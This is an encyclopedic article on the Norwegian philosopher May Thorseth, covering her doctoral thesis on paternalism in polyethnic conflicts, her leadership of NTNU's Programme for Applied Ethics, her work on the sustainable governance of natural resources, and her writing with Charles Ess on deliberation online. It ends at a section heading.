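# May Thorseth: Career and Work in Applied Ethics at NTNU

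## Education, early posts and the doctoral thesis on paternalism

May Thorseth (born 1957) is a Norwegian philosopher and professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, where she has directed the Programme for Applied Ethics since 2001. Her NTNU staff page, *May Thorseth*, lists political philosophy, research ethics, multicultural conflicts, democracy and artificial intelligence among her interests. Publication registers often give her name as May Britt Thorseth.

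Applied ethics is the branch of ethics that deals with concrete moral questions in areas such as medicine, technology, research and the environment. Applied ethicists tend to start with a particular case, such as a situation in a hospital ward or a research proposal, and use whatever theory helps them work out what the people involved ought to do. Moral theorists may instead ask what makes any action right.

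Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. The usual example is a law that makes drivers wear seat belts for their own protection. In a much-used definition from 1972, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin described it as interference with a person's liberty of action, justified only by reasons that concern that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Banning a drug is therefore paternalistic if the reason is to protect its users, but not if it is to protect their neighbours. Liberals tend to distrust paternalism because it treats adults like children. Those who defend some of it usually point to a defect in the choice, such as that the person lacked information or acted under pressure.

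Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions gain legitimacy from public reasoning among those affected, not from voting alone. Deliberative democrats think something has gone wrong when a majority outvotes a minority without hearing it, even if the count was correct. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tied this view to discourse ethics, a theory he developed alongside Karl-Otto Apel, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a discussion free of coercion. Thorseth's early work concerns a kind of conflict in which, she thinks, free discussion may need some paternalism to get started, although the two seem opposed because paternalists override what people say they want and deliberative democrats rely on it.

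### From Levanger to SINTEF

Thorseth trained first as a schoolteacher. NTNU's *Curriculum vitae for May Thorseth* lists a three-year general teaching course at the college in Levanger, north of Trondheim, dated 1976–79 and 1984. She began teaching at the University of Trondheim, which later became part of NTNU, in autumn 1981 as a teaching assistant in logic, argumentation theory and philosophy of science. From 1982 to 1986 she assisted in logic and the history of philosophy.

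In 1986 Thorseth took the *magistergrad*, an older Norwegian degree at master's level, with a thesis titled in English "Universalism or relativism? Some reflections on reason, the subject and the historical-social world". Universalists in ethics hold that at least some moral standards apply to everyone, while relativists hold that moral standards apply only within a culture or a period. She discussed relativism again in a 2007 talk, "Global Ethics: Why relativism must be refuted".

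She stayed on as a lecturer in logic and the history of philosophy until 1991, while also taking a research course in philosophy of science and studying applied linguistics. In 1990–91 she also lectured in philosophy of science at the University of Bergen. From 1992 to 1994 she lectured in Trondheim again, in philosophy and *livssyn* (roughly "philosophy of life").

Her main work had moved outside the philosophy department by then. From 1991 to 2000 she was a researcher at SINTEF, a large research institute in Trondheim, where she studied working life in connection with technology and migration. The job came with in-house courses on project work, research methods and marketing. In 1995 SINTEF's institute IFIM published her report on Norwegian-language teaching as an instrument of integration (*Norskopplæring som virkemiddel i integreringsarbeidet*). The subject borders on paternalism, which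 she was about to take up for her doctorate, because a state that teaches newcomers its language does so partly for their own good, while also equipping them to argue back.

The philosophical side of the doctorate seems to have come together around 1993. Between 1992 and 1994 Thorseth took four research courses under the Norwegian Research Council's ethics programme, including two in 1993 on cultural pluralism and discourse ethics. Also in 1993, she won a research scholarship from the council's programme on international migration and ethnic relations. Her project was to study social integration through communication theory and identify the limits to organising it. A 1994 SINTEF report on philosophy and rhetoric, subtitled "Convince or persuade?", included an interview with Apel. The distinction matters to discourse ethicists because convincing people means giving them reasons they can test,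 while persuasion can work in other ways.

### The Gothenburg doctorate

Thorseth held a PhD position at the Department of Philosophy of the University of Gothenburg in Sweden from 1995 to 1999, overlapping with her years at SINTEF. The Norwegian council's ethics programme gave her a doctoral scholarship for 1997–99. Her supervisor was Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish moral philosopher well known for defending utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. She defended her thesis, *Legitimate and Illegitimate Paternalism in Polyethnic Conflicts*, on 20 February 1999. The book is in English, has 214 pages and is number 8 in the university's philosophy series, *Acta philosophica Gothoburgensia*.

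A polyethnic conflict is a conflict between ethnic or cultural groups living in one society. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka had made the word "polyethnic" somewhat better known in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), which uses it for states that immigration has made diverse, as opposed to states that contain several long-settled nations. Accusations of paternalism are especially sensitive in such conflicts because a majority that claims to know what is good for a minority may be presenting its own customs as the minority's welfare.

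Thorseth continued with the subject in three shorter pieces. "Diskursiv tvang til autonomi" ("Discursive coercion to autonomy") appeared in 2000 in a volume honouring the Trondheim philosopher Sverre Sløgedal. An article on multicultural conflicts followed in 2001, in Norwegian and English versions, and an article on fundamentalism in 2002. Thorseth published the 2001 and 2002 articles two and three years after her defence, so the thesis may differ from them in detail.

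### When paternalism is legitimate

In *Multicultural Conflicts* (2001), Thorseth argued that once people contest a cultural norm, it is no longer internal to the group and should be open to discourse. This challenges a familiar defence of leaving minorities alone, which holds that outsiders have no standing in a group's internal affairs. Her wording still allows that a group may have such affairs.

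Thorseth also held that solving a multicultural conflict requires the people discussing it to be autonomous agents, meaning that they form their views for themselves. Kant called the opposite heteronomy, where something outside a person's will directs it. But in her view nobody becomes autonomous alone, because the freedom to be unique and different presupposes belonging to other people and depending on them. Here she drew on Charles Taylor, another Canadian philosopher, who thinks people work out who they are in dialogue with those close to them. Yet the family or congregation that taught someone to speak can also make it very hard for her to say no. Thorseth saw this as a tension between freedom and constraint within the struggle for tolerance and respect.

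Thorseth took the idea of communication without constraint from discourse ethics. She emphasized the possibility of an unconstrained "yes" or "no", whereas readers usually see Habermas as a philosopher of consensus. A person's agreement counts for little if she could not have refused. Thorseth drew from this possibility an ideal of "infinite dissent", presumably a discussion in which participants can always object.

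Thorseth argued that paternalism might be required to make a community of autonomous agents possible. It would have to prevent heteronomous agreement and promote autonomous disagreement. Suppose (the example is not hers) that a woman in a close-knit religious community tells an official that she accepts its rule against higher education for women. If she has never been in a position to refuse, her agreement is the sort Thorseth distrusts. Under Thorseth's argument, the official could interfere for the woman's own good by arranging for her to discuss the rule away from her elders, without telling her what to conclude. But simply enrolling her at a university would replace one outside authority with another.

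For Thorseth, the legitimacy of paternalism therefore depends on how the interference affects people's ability to answer for themselves. Under her supervisor's utilitarianism, it would depend instead on whether the interference left people better off. Thorseth also states her claim cautiously, writing that paternalism "might" be required and, in the 2002 article, that it is "sometimes" required.

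### Religion and enforced argument

Thorseth's article *Fundamentalism and legitimate paternalism* appeared in 2002 in *Mennesker og Rettigheter*, a Norwegian human-rights journal, alongside several others on religion and rights. In one of these, *Reason, rights and religion*, Kai Ingolf Johannessen followed the American political philosopher John Rawls. He argued that believers may have strong religious reasons, but in politics and human rights they have to justify them on terms valid in public reasoning. Thorseth was less concerned with what kind of reason a person gives than with how the person holds it.

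She defined fundamentalism procedurally, as being closed to arguments and revision. On this definition no religious value is fundamentalist in itself, so a devout believer who is willing to argue about her faith is not a fundamentalist. Western, democratic and liberal values might be held in a fundamentalist way as much as Islamic ones, for example by a liberal who refuses to hear a case against free speech.

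Thorseth's proposed remedy was "enforced argumentation", making people argue about contested norms and values, which she thought might be a form of legitimate paternalism. She had mainly religious values in mind, though she thought the argument could apply to any moral value. To answer the objection that forcing believers to argue about their religion violates their freedom of religion, she used the British historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, and positive freedom, being one's own master. If freedom of religion is negative, any paternalism towards believers violates it. Thorseth held that autonomy is closely related to positive freedom and that freedom of religion should be understood in the same way. On this view, believers who are closed to argument are less free even when no one interferes with them, and an intervention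 that reopens the argument can protect the right it appears to infringe. This seems to be what she meant by an "internal relation" between autonomy and legitimate paternalism.

She discussed examples of special interest in the Nordic countries, and neighbouring articles covered disputes there. Ulla Schmidt asked whether Norway should keep its ban on blasphemy. Malin Wimelius examined Swedish debates over halal slaughter and the building of mosques, and found that they seemed to lack any reference to freedom of religion. By Thorseth's criterion, a religious association that refused to discuss its rule on slaughter would be fundamentalist, and so would an animal-welfare authority that treated its own regulation as beyond argument. Neither would be fundamentalist merely because of its view on how an animal should die, and enforced argumentation would have to bind both.

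### Where the argument is open to attack

*Mennesker og Rettigheter* (2002) also published an unsigned reference list that almost certainly belongs to Thorseth's article, since it includes four of her works. The list includes Dworkin and Joel Feinberg on paternalism, Berlin on liberty, and Taylor's essay "What's wrong with negative liberty". Several of the philosophers listed would have disagreed with her conclusion. The list also includes a history of prostitution and *Anna Karenina*.

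Isaiah Berlin thought positive freedom especially open to abuse, because a ruler who claims to know what people's real selves want can coerce them and call it liberation. Thorseth's "discursive coercion to autonomy" sounds much like what he warned against, but it has some protection against his objection. She would enforce argument, and a person the state requires to argue may still hold exactly the same norm afterward, whereas Berlin's ruler has settled the answer beforehand. This protection lasts only as long as whoever runs the discussion is willing to lose the argument.

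The objection from Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist who contributed to the debate on minority rights, is harder to answer. He argued that a liberal society should tolerate even communities that place no value on autonomy, provided their members are free to leave. In his view, the "autonomous agent" is one culture's ideal, and requiring it of everyone takes sides. The procedural definition of fundamentalism doesn't quite escape this objection, because openness to revision is also a value, and some religious traditions reject it. The best reply on the list comes from the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who warned in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" that rights for a minority group can strengthen the men who already control it. If Okin is right, a state that stays out is not neutral, because it leaves the matter to those who already speak for the group. Much of the disagreement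 then depends on whether the people with the least say can actually refuse or leave, which is a factual question whose answer will differ between communities.

The word "contested" also raises a difficulty. If one dissenting member is enough to contest a norm, nearly every norm in every community is open to enforced discussion. If outside objections count too, a majority can force discussion of any minority custom just by disliking it. Thorseth's insistence that liberal values can also be fundamentalist helps somewhat, since it exposes the majority's norms to the same treatment, but it leaves open who would enforce discussion against a majority.

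Thorseth continued to speak about freedom and coercion to varied audiences. In 2002, she spoke about the subject at a conference of migration researchers, a SINTEF meeting on roads and transport, and the opening of a globalisation programme at NTNU. She was still using the procedural definition of fundamentalism in *Deliberation Online* (Thorseth, 2011), where she applied it to communication on the internet.

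## The Programme for Applied Ethics at NTNU

Thorseth returned to the philosophy department in Trondheim as an associate professor in 2000. Until 2002 she taught argumentation theory there as part of *examen philosophicum*, the introductory philosophy course that Norwegian universities require of most students. She wrote a working paper on scientific argument for the course in 2001. The Programme for Applied Ethics started in autumn 2001 with Thorseth as director, and she has led it ever since, as a senior researcher from 2002, an associate professor again from 2005 and a full professor from 2008. According to NTNU, a faculty scholarship in 2007 helped her qualify for the professorship. She spent the first half of 2006 at Cambridge and a sabbatical in 2018–19 at Leeds, Cambridge and Utrecht.

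### How the programme works

According to NTNU's *About the Programme*, the Research Council of Norway funded the programme for its first three years, and NTNU has paid for it since 2004. Support from the university's leadership seems to have helped the programme continue after the grant ended. In NTNU's *Relevant i 20 år* (2021) ("Relevant for 20 years"), written for the programme's anniversary, Eva Hilde Murvold noted that the leadership had wanted it from the start and still did.

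An interfaculty board manages the programme. NTNU's *Advisory board* lists members from seven faculties and the Trondheim Academy of Fine Art, including a physicist and a professor of biomechanics, as well as two students. Besides Thorseth, the core staff listed in NTNU's *Programme for Applied Ethics staff* are two permanent academics, Siri Granum Carson and Rune Nydal, and one senior adviser. The programme also has twelve associated researchers, several of them in other departments.

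Under the mandate in NTNU's *Programme for Applied Ethics*, the staff arrange Ethics Days and similar events, help degree programmes that include ethics, and start research with colleagues on ethical issues in those colleagues' fields. An ethics committee usually approves or rejects a project that someone else has designed. Ethicists who join a project early can influence its design, but they become dependent on people whose work they may have to criticise. Still, the programme's staff have sometimes raised awkward questions about their employer. In 2016, for example, Thorseth, Carson and Nydal wrote in the university newspaper about whether NTNU should cooperate with Israel on petroleum research.

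The programme has its own publication series, which began with a volume on internet research. Thorseth edited the second volume, *Anvendt etikk ved NTNU* (2003) ("Applied ethics at NTNU"), a 72-page report in which Carson asked whether corporate social responsibility is business ethics, a marketing principle or both. Later volumes dealt with globalisation and pseudoscience. At the programme's tenth anniversary, in December 2011, Thorseth spoke on whether liberal and democratic discourse should include all extreme utterances, a question close to that of her thesis. In 2017 the programme held a seminar on drones with NTNU's research ethics committee. In 2020 the programme and the committee discussed *tellekanter*, the Norwegian nickname for counting publications to reward research, and its effect on scientific quality. The programme marked its twentieth year with an online workshop on the ethics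 of Covid-19.

Thorseth supervised five master's students between 2006 and 2008 through Erasmus Mundus, a European Union scheme for joint degrees. One of them, Alejandro Gramaglia, wrote about silence in theories of democratic deliberation, using the isolated peoples of the Amazon as a case study. These peoples are a hard case for deliberative democrats because they avoid discussion with outsiders. Since 2005 she has also supervised six doctoral students. Cornelia Vikan's thesis (2019) examined the core values of the Norwegian Armed Forces (respect, responsibility and courage) in light of the war in Afghanistan.

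The programme also aims to support doctoral training elsewhere in the university. In August 2013, it and NTNU's Globalisation Programme ran a PhD course on deliberating controversies, where Thorseth lectured on *Discursive obstacles to sustainability* (2013). Doctoral training also covers research ethics. In *Opplæring i forskningsetikk ved NTNU* ("Training in research ethics at NTNU"), Carson (2025) described the PhD-level teaching, including a course from 2019, and a set of recorded conversations with experts. NTNU put the conversations on its website and into its routines for new employees, and encouraged departments and research groups to use them. Carson's slide on this ends "Now what…?", which suggests that getting busy researchers to use such material is the harder part. The programme's website also links to an NTNU Ethics Portal.

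### *Etikk i praksis*, method and moral expertise

The programme launched *Etikk i praksis*, the Nordic Journal of Applied Ethics, at a seminar on 19 November 2007. The invitation, NTNU's *Lanseringsseminar* (2007), described the journal as a Nordic meeting place for research on subjects from biotechnology and childhood to business and the internet. Harald Grimen spoke first, on "The ethics wave: institutionalised distrust?" Organisations were increasingly asking for ethical expertise, possibly because they no longer trusted their own people to behave well without it. Thorseth sat on the journal's editorial council from 2007 and has co-edited the journal since 2013. In 2014 she and Carson devoted an issue to the "ethics wave" in professional training and practice.

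Much of her writing for the journal consists of short editorials, often with Allen Alvarez. *Finding Balance in Normative Toolkits* (2019), written with Alvarez and Carson, is their most explicit statement on method. It distinguishes deductive from inductive methods. Deductive methods start from a theory or principle and apply it to the case. For example, a utilitarian might calculate which option produces the most welfare, and a doctor might go through the four principles common in medical ethics: autonomy, justice, beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (not doing harm). Inductive methods start from the details of the case and look for norms there, for example by asking the people involved what they value.

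The editors thought ethicists can sometimes mix the two, even when the theories behind them conflict. They compared this to reflective equilibrium, a procedure John Rawls took from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. One moves back and forth between general theories and considered judgments about cases, revising either until they fit. Suppose a hospital ethicist believes that patients should always decide for themselves, but also feels sure that nurses should stop a delirious man from walking out at night. She can limit her principle to patients who are able to decide, or conclude that she was wrong about the man.

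An article in the same issue illustrates why pure deduction may be of limited use. Anders Melin and David Kronlid applied the capabilities approach, which judges a policy by what it enables people to do and be, to Swedish energy policy and its effects on future people. A strict deduction would require knowing how each energy scenario affects everyone concerned, and nobody knows that about people not yet born. Melin and Kronlid instead gave reasons for avoiding certain risks and questioned whether lower economic growth would be such a disadvantage.

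The editorial ends by comparing methods to tools that one picks to suit the task. This makes the choice of method seem a little too easy. People in a moral dispute, unlike a carpenter making a door, often disagree about what the finished result should look like, and someone who is free to choose her method can choose the one that gives the answer she already wanted. Reflective equilibrium offers some protection because it exposes her own judgments to revision, but two careful people may still reach different conclusions.

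Thorseth's article "Moralsk ekspertise og anvendt etikk" ("Moral expertise and applied ethics"), published in 2021 in the Norwegian online philosophy journal *Salongen*, is about what an ethicist is an expert in if method doesn't settle the answer. Governments appoint ethicists to advisory commissions even though, as OsloMet's *The role of ethics commissions and moral experts in democracies* points out, the existence of moral expertise is highly contentious. The claim that it exists can mean that ethicists are right about moral questions more often than other people, or, in a weaker version, only that they are better at working out what a moral position implies and whether the arguments for it are valid.

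The weaker claim is much easier to defend and more compatible with deliberative democracy. An ethicist who explains what follows from people's views leaves the decision to them. If ethicists were experts in the strong sense, people might be tempted to let them decide for everyone else, which is close to the paternalism that Thorseth's thesis treated as illegitimate. Even experts in the weak sense have some power, though, because they influence which implications a committee hears about.

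### Governing natural resources

From 2012 to 2015 Thorseth managed a project called *Applied Ethics: Technology and Governance of Health and Natural Resources*, with funding from the Research Council of Norway, and Alvarez coordinated it. According to NTNU's *Ethical perspectives*, one of its central issues was how natural resources create institutions and political systems. A fishery, for instance, needs rules about who may catch what, and whoever writes the rules gains power over everyone who fishes there. The project ended with a conference in May 2015 on what people owe to future generations.

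She worked on related projects in the same years. She and the political scientist Jennifer Bailey led a series of dialogues on fish farming, and she headed the ethics part of a study of how Norwegians justify decisions about farmland. In *Rights to a Green Future*, a European research network that ran from 2011 to 2015, she led a working group on the psychological and institutional obstacles to sustainable policies.

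Thorseth also edited *The Politics of Sustainability* (Birnbacher and Thorseth, 2015) with the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. Its twelve chapters examine why people and governments that accept a responsibility for future generations do so little about it. Some contributors looked for the cause in democracy itself. Others proposed remedies, including a fourth branch of government to represent future generations and a "libertarian paternalism" that would steer people towards sustainable choices without forbidding unsustainable ones.

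Thorseth's own chapter is called "Limitations to democratic governance of natural resources". She had written on the same problem a year earlier in *Institutional Obstacles to Sustainable Governance of Natural Resources* (2014), where she argued that people misjudge their own interests and fail to coordinate their actions, which threatens the balance between economic and ecological development. She adopted the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's criticism of the belief in endless technological growth, which he thought also endangered people's morals.

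As a remedy, she proposed in that article deliberative democracy with better-informed publics, an idea she took from the American philosopher John Dewey. She added reflective judgment, Kant's term for judging a particular case without a general rule in advance. She wanted to counter the isolation of interests. For example, a fisherman who thinks only of this year's catch and an official who thinks only of this year's budget may each be acting sensibly, yet together they can deplete the fish stocks.

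Her main example was the fishing policy of Guangdong, a province in southern China. *Governance Towards a Green Future* (Thorseth and Schuppert, 2018) uses this example again to examine how Agenda 21, the United Nations' 1992 plan for sustainable development, works locally. The plan gives local authorities a large role, partly so that people will feel that the project is theirs. In Guangdong this put the provincial Fisheries Management Bureau in charge. The bureau owned a huge fishing company and was responsible for its own budget, so it had a strong financial reason to allow fishing. Officials responsible for protecting the environment had no say in how it carried out the protection policy. Informal ties between patrons and clients made things worse, many local people had no other source of food or income, and overfishing and pollution continued.

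Thorseth and Schuppert's second case is the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river in India. The planners meant to bring water to drought-prone parts of Gujarat and electricity to three states. The project displaced an estimated 100,000 people, while the water went to new industries near the cities and did not reach its final destination. City dwellers who were already fairly well off became better off at the expense of the rural poor. They think development of this kind can pass as sustainable because the usual concept of sustainability doesn't capture such losses.

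Thorseth and Schuppert didn't think that private restraint would be enough. If rich people use less fuel, the price falls and somebody else burns it, which economists call the rebound effect. They proposed collective environmental rights, which would belong to communities rather than individuals and would also cover non-human nature. They based duties to future people on reciprocity, arguing that people alive now have benefited from what earlier generations left them and can pass the benefit on.

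Guangdong is a poor test of democracy because China is not a democracy. Thorseth and Schuppert acknowledged that the coordination fails "at least" in developing and non-democratic countries. The failure in Guangdong looks mostly like a conflict of interest, which a government could remove without public deliberation by taking the fishing company away from the bureau. The case does count against the hope that giving power to local bodies will by itself protect nature. To show that elected politicians are short-sighted, Thorseth and Schuppert relied on a more general argument, that voters notice cheap energy next year but not a flood that never happens.

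In *A Review of "The Politics of Sustainability"*, the Brazilian physicist José Goldemberg (2015) objected to the book's claim that elected politicians' incentives lie in keeping power and winning re-election, which he thought too gloomy. The sentence he quoted is on page 55, two pages after Thorseth's chapter ends, but his objection affects any argument about the limits of democracy. He pointed out that the US Congress supported President Roosevelt in joining the Second World War despite strong isolationist feeling. This is an odd example, since Congress declared war the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and climate change has no comparable single event. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, would have been a better example. Thorseth and Schuppert cite it themselves as a success for voluntary cooperation between states.

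A more serious problem for Thorseth is that deliberation may not work. *Exploring prospects of deliberation in intractable natural resource management conflicts*, a study by researchers at Umeå University, followed two disputes in northern Sweden. In both, the participants remained as polarised as before or became more so, despite the deliberative activities. Two cases can't refute deliberative democracy. Its defenders can always reply that the discussion was not good enough, but that makes it hard to say what evidence would count against deliberation as a remedy.

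The Umeå researchers recommended more attention to history, institutions and Indigenous rights, which brings them fairly close to Thorseth's idea of collective rights. A community with a recognised right to its river does not have to win an argument before anyone takes its interests seriously. But her early work makes it easy to see a weakness in collective rights. Someone has to exercise them on the community's behalf, and the members with the least say may have little influence over who does.

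Thorseth has continued to write on the environment. Her publications include a 2017 article with Bailey on value and growth in John Locke's liberalism, and a 2021 chapter on the ethics of Norway's uncultivated land. She also advised four European Union water projects on ethics: BINGO, on water management under climate change; STOP-IT, on protecting waterworks against physical and digital attacks; and NextGen and ULTIMATE, on water in a circular economy.

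## Ethics and democracy online, and the work with Charles Ess

Thorseth's remedy for short-sighted environmental policy was better-informed publics and reflective judgment, an idea that came from her earlier work on the internet. From the early 2000s she asked whether people who live far apart and disagree can reason together online. She did much of this work with Charles Ess, an American philosopher who specialises in the ethics of digital media.

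Ess taught at Drury University in Missouri. In 1998 he and Fay Sudweeks, of Murdoch University in Australia, started a series of conferences on culture and communication technology. He also helped write the first ethical guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers, which appeared in 2002. Ess (2005) signed *19.064 new publication & workshop on computing & ethics*, an announcement to a humanities mailing list, as "Professor II" (a part-time professor) in NTNU's globalisation and applied ethics programmes. He later moved to Oslo, and the University of Oslo lists a 2021 chapter on truth and trust in digital publics among his publications.

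### The joint publications

Some of what Thorseth and Ess published seems to have grown out of workshops, though the evidence is mostly matching titles. In October 2003 the Programme for Applied Ethics held a workshop called "Technology in a Multicultural and Global Society". Thorseth and Ess edited a 145-page book with the same title in 2005, which NTNU's *Earlier publications* lists as number 6 in the programme's series. They hoped it would help bridge gaps between research fields. A new edition followed in 2009.

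In 2006 Thorseth and Ess wrote "Neither relativism nor imperialism", the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Ess describes the issue as being about global information ethics, with emancipation, privacy and regulation as its themes. It most closely matches a 2005 meeting called "Bridging Cultures", where Thorseth gave a talk on worldwide deliberation online, which is also the subject of her own article in the issue.

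The link is clearest for their next special issue, on Kant. In March 2007 the programme and the philosophy department held a workshop on Kant and new technology, where Thorseth gave a talk with the same title as the article she published in the issue a year later. *Kant and information ethics* (Ess and Thorseth, 2008) introduced the collection, whose subjects included search engines and virtual reality.

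Two more pieces appeared in 2010. One was a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, "Global information and computer ethics", which has no obvious link to a workshop. The other, *Mobile/ubiquitous computing*, introduced an issue of *Etikk i praksis* on mobile phones and computers built into everyday surroundings. In it, Ess, Søraker and Thorseth (2010) noted that ethicists had written a great deal about laptops and desktops but were only beginning to think about these newer devices.

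Thorseth and Ess then edited *Trust and Virtual Worlds* (2011). Her chapter, "Virtuality and Trust in Broadened Thinking Online", closely resembles a talk she gave in 2009 at a meeting on the philosophy of virtuality. NTNU lists a 2008 workshop on trust among the meetings she organised, but not the 2009 meeting. The book may draw on both events.

### Neither relativism nor imperialism

The title of the 2006 introduction names two opposite mistakes that can be made when people from different cultures use the same technology. One is imperialism, which imposes one culture's norms on everybody. The other is relativism, which Thorseth had discussed in her 1986 thesis.

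Ess thought engineers could be imperialists without meaning to be, a problem he called "computer-mediated colonization". A paper at the first of his conferences described how Western designers had assumed that an information system should be open to all its users. But the Aboriginal peoples it was meant for had rules about who may know what, and did not speak the names of the dead.

Ess thought relativism was an incoherent defence against this, because relativists tell everyone to be tolerant while denying that any norm applies to everyone. Relativism also gives people in different cultures little to say to each other.

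His alternative was a form of ethical pluralism in which people can share a norm but apply it differently. He took the model from Aristotle, who pointed out that we call both an apple and an appetite healthy. The apple helps to produce health and the appetite is a sign of it, so the word has two meanings, but both relate to health.

Privacy is Ess's best-known example. In Germany and the United States, privacy is mainly an individual right. In China and Thailand it has traditionally belonged more to the family or group, and a Buddhist who regards the self as an illusion may see little reason to protect a private sphere around it. Ess thought that both ideas of privacy could be interpretations of one norm, whereas an imperialist would say that the Thais had misunderstood privacy and a relativist would say that the two ideas are unrelated. On Ess's view, researchers from several countries could,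 for instance, agree to protect privacy without agreeing on whose consent they need.

This works well as long as the two kinds of privacy don't conflict. Suppose a father reads his daughter's messages. Individual privacy protects her from him, but family privacy protects him from anyone who wants to interfere. Telling her that both apply a shared norm doesn't help her much. Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher who works on Confucian ethics, raised a similar worry, that this pluralism tolerates too much and can't settle conflicts. Ess replied that people have to judge whether a practice really applies the shared norm, and that they can correct their judgments. He also accepted that one must sometimes simply take a stand.

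Thorseth put more weight on taking a stand. In *Deliberation Online*, she defended a value pluralism on which conflicting goods, such as a community's cohesion and its members' freedom, can both be valuable. She added that recognising another culture requires judging its practices. On this view, someone who claims to understand a practice but declines to judge it fails to take that culture's members seriously as participants in an argument.

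That seems right about judging, but Thorseth went further and held that not interfering with human rights abuses amounts to saying that they are right by the abusers' standards. This doesn't follow, since a government may condemn a practice abroad and still stay out because it expects intervention to make things worse.

### Kant's reflective judgment on the internet

Thorseth looked to Kant for a way to judge across cultures without just applying one's own rules to everyone else. In *Worldwide deliberation and public use of reason online* (2006), she traced the idea of deliberation through the history of philosophy and linked it to Kant's concept of public reason. She also treated rhetoric as part of deliberation, and argued that the internet both challenges the old theories and suggests how to revise them. She cited *Inclusion and Democracy* by the American philosopher Iris Marion Young,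 who thought that a strict preference for calm argument favours people with the education to produce it, and that rhetoric and storytelling help others take part.

She turned to judgment in "Reflective Judgment and Enlarged Thinking Online" (2008), and reused parts of that article in later work. The argument starts from Kant's distinction between two kinds of judgment. In a determinant judgment, one has a rule and applies it to a case, as a traffic warden does with a badly parked car. In a reflective judgment, one has only the case and has to look for something universal in it. Kant's main example was taste. Someone who finds a piece of music beautiful can't prove it from a rule, but she means more than that she likes it, since she expects other people to agree.

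Enlarged thinking entitles her to expect this. Kant gave three maxims for sound thinking: to think for oneself, to think from the standpoint of everyone else, and to think consistently. The second is enlarged thinking, which Thorseth later preferred to call "broadened". A person who follows it compares her judgment with the possible judgments of others, and so notices where it depends on her own circumstances. She doesn't have to count how many people actually agree with her.

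Kant kept reflective judgment out of politics, but Thorseth followed two later philosophers, Hannah Arendt and Seyla Benhabib, who applied it there. Arendt held that a judgment is valid only for the people who take part in judging. If so, a judgment can be valid for more people when more of them take part, which helps explain the appeal of a worldwide network.

A person can practise enlarged thinking alone, since it concerns possible judgments. Thorseth thought the internet could still help, roughly because people can't imagine a standpoint they know nothing about. Online they can meet particular individuals and hear their stories, where offline they might know only a stereotype. She suspected that they would then see that people disagree about moral norms as much within a culture as between cultures.

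Thorseth thought that online exchange supports enlarged thinking only if participants are open to counter-arguments and connect what they say about their own situation to something that people elsewhere could also accept. She took the second requirement from the political theorist John Dryzek.

Thorseth's main example, in *Deliberation Online*, comes from the newspapers. In January 2002 a Kurdish man in Sweden killed his daughter Fadime, who had a Swedish boyfriend and had spoken publicly against arranged marriage. The media called it an honour killing, but Fadime's sister called it the act of a sick man. Thorseth preferred the sister's description because sickness can affect anyone, whereas "honour" ties the killing to one culture. She noted that both critics and defenders of such killings could use the cultural description.

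The sister's description has a drawback too. People don't argue with an illness, so they would stop discussing the norm that Fadime had contested, and by Thorseth's own standard contested norms are the ones people ought to discuss. It seems better to say that no parent may kill a child for choosing a partner. That principle is as general as Thorseth could want, and people can still ask why this father thought otherwise.

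### Polls, blogs and Second Life

Thorseth considered several kinds of online communication that might serve this purpose. The most orderly was deliberative polling, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens on an issue, bring them together to discuss it with experts and politicians, and then poll them again. The change in their answers is supposed to show what the public would think if it had time to become informed. The philosopher Robert Cavalier had built PICOLA, software for deliberative polling online with live audio and video.

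Blogs were less orderly, and Thorseth liked them partly for that reason. A blogger tells a particular story and the reader has to work out what it means for anyone else, as in reflective judgment. Yrsa Stenius, then Sweden's press ombudsman, had complained that blogs were a chaotic cacophony without the critical structure that democracy needs. Thorseth replied that structured debate in the media gives power to journalists, and that blogs partly escape that power. For her, the difficulty was making people aware of the limits of their own judgment, and many voices might help with that. She imagined people starting with blogs and moving on to something more organised, such as an online poll.

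She was most hopeful about virtual worlds, especially Second Life, where users interact through characters they create. She thought playing a role might train the imagination that enlarged thinking requires. She also cited a 2007 virtual strike over pay by Italian IBM employees as evidence that the line between acting online and offline was disappearing. The strike is good evidence of that, but strikers can put pressure on an employer together without considering the employer's standpoint.

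There was less evidence on deliberation. Thorseth reported that trials of online discussion between politicians and voters had gone well, but that activity fell once the trials ended. This matters for her two-step plan because it suggests that people tend to stop deliberating when nobody organises it.

### The polarisation objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already made the main case against this optimism in *Republic.com* (2001). He feared that people would use the internet to create a "Daily Me", a newspaper with only what they wanted to read. He also drew on research into group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. For example, people who mildly oppose immigration may oppose it strongly after discussing it together.

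Thorseth knew the objection and answered it only in part. She acknowledged that the reports conflicted, declined to discuss them in detail, and called for more empirical research. She claimed that internet users can't avoid noticing that others have different tastes and opinions, which makes those differences harder to ignore. Sunstein held that users can avoid noticing them, or can at least arrange to meet the other side only as an object of ridicule.

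Her better defence is that she recommended thinking from other people's standpoint, which a polarising group fails to do. Polarisation therefore doesn't show that enlarged thinking is a bad ideal, though it does count against her hope that blogs and virtual worlds would encourage it. Deliberative polls are less exposed to the objection, since a random sample will usually contain people who disagree. Even then, success isn't certain, as the two disputes over natural resources in northern Sweden showed.

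Later writers have mostly been gloomier. The Lowy Institute's *Overcoming digital threats to democracy* uses Stenius's word, describing a more "cacophonous" public sphere where productive dialogue is harder, and says disinformation has added to polarisation. Designers have responded by building the structure that blogs lacked. *Reason against the machine?* (2022), a review of mass online deliberation, reports that they want their platforms to counter the declining quality of online debate, and that language-processing software might let them move from small groups to crowds. Their approach keeps Thorseth's aim but abandons the idea that an unstructured internet would largely achieve it.

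### *The Onlife Manifesto* and fictitious publics

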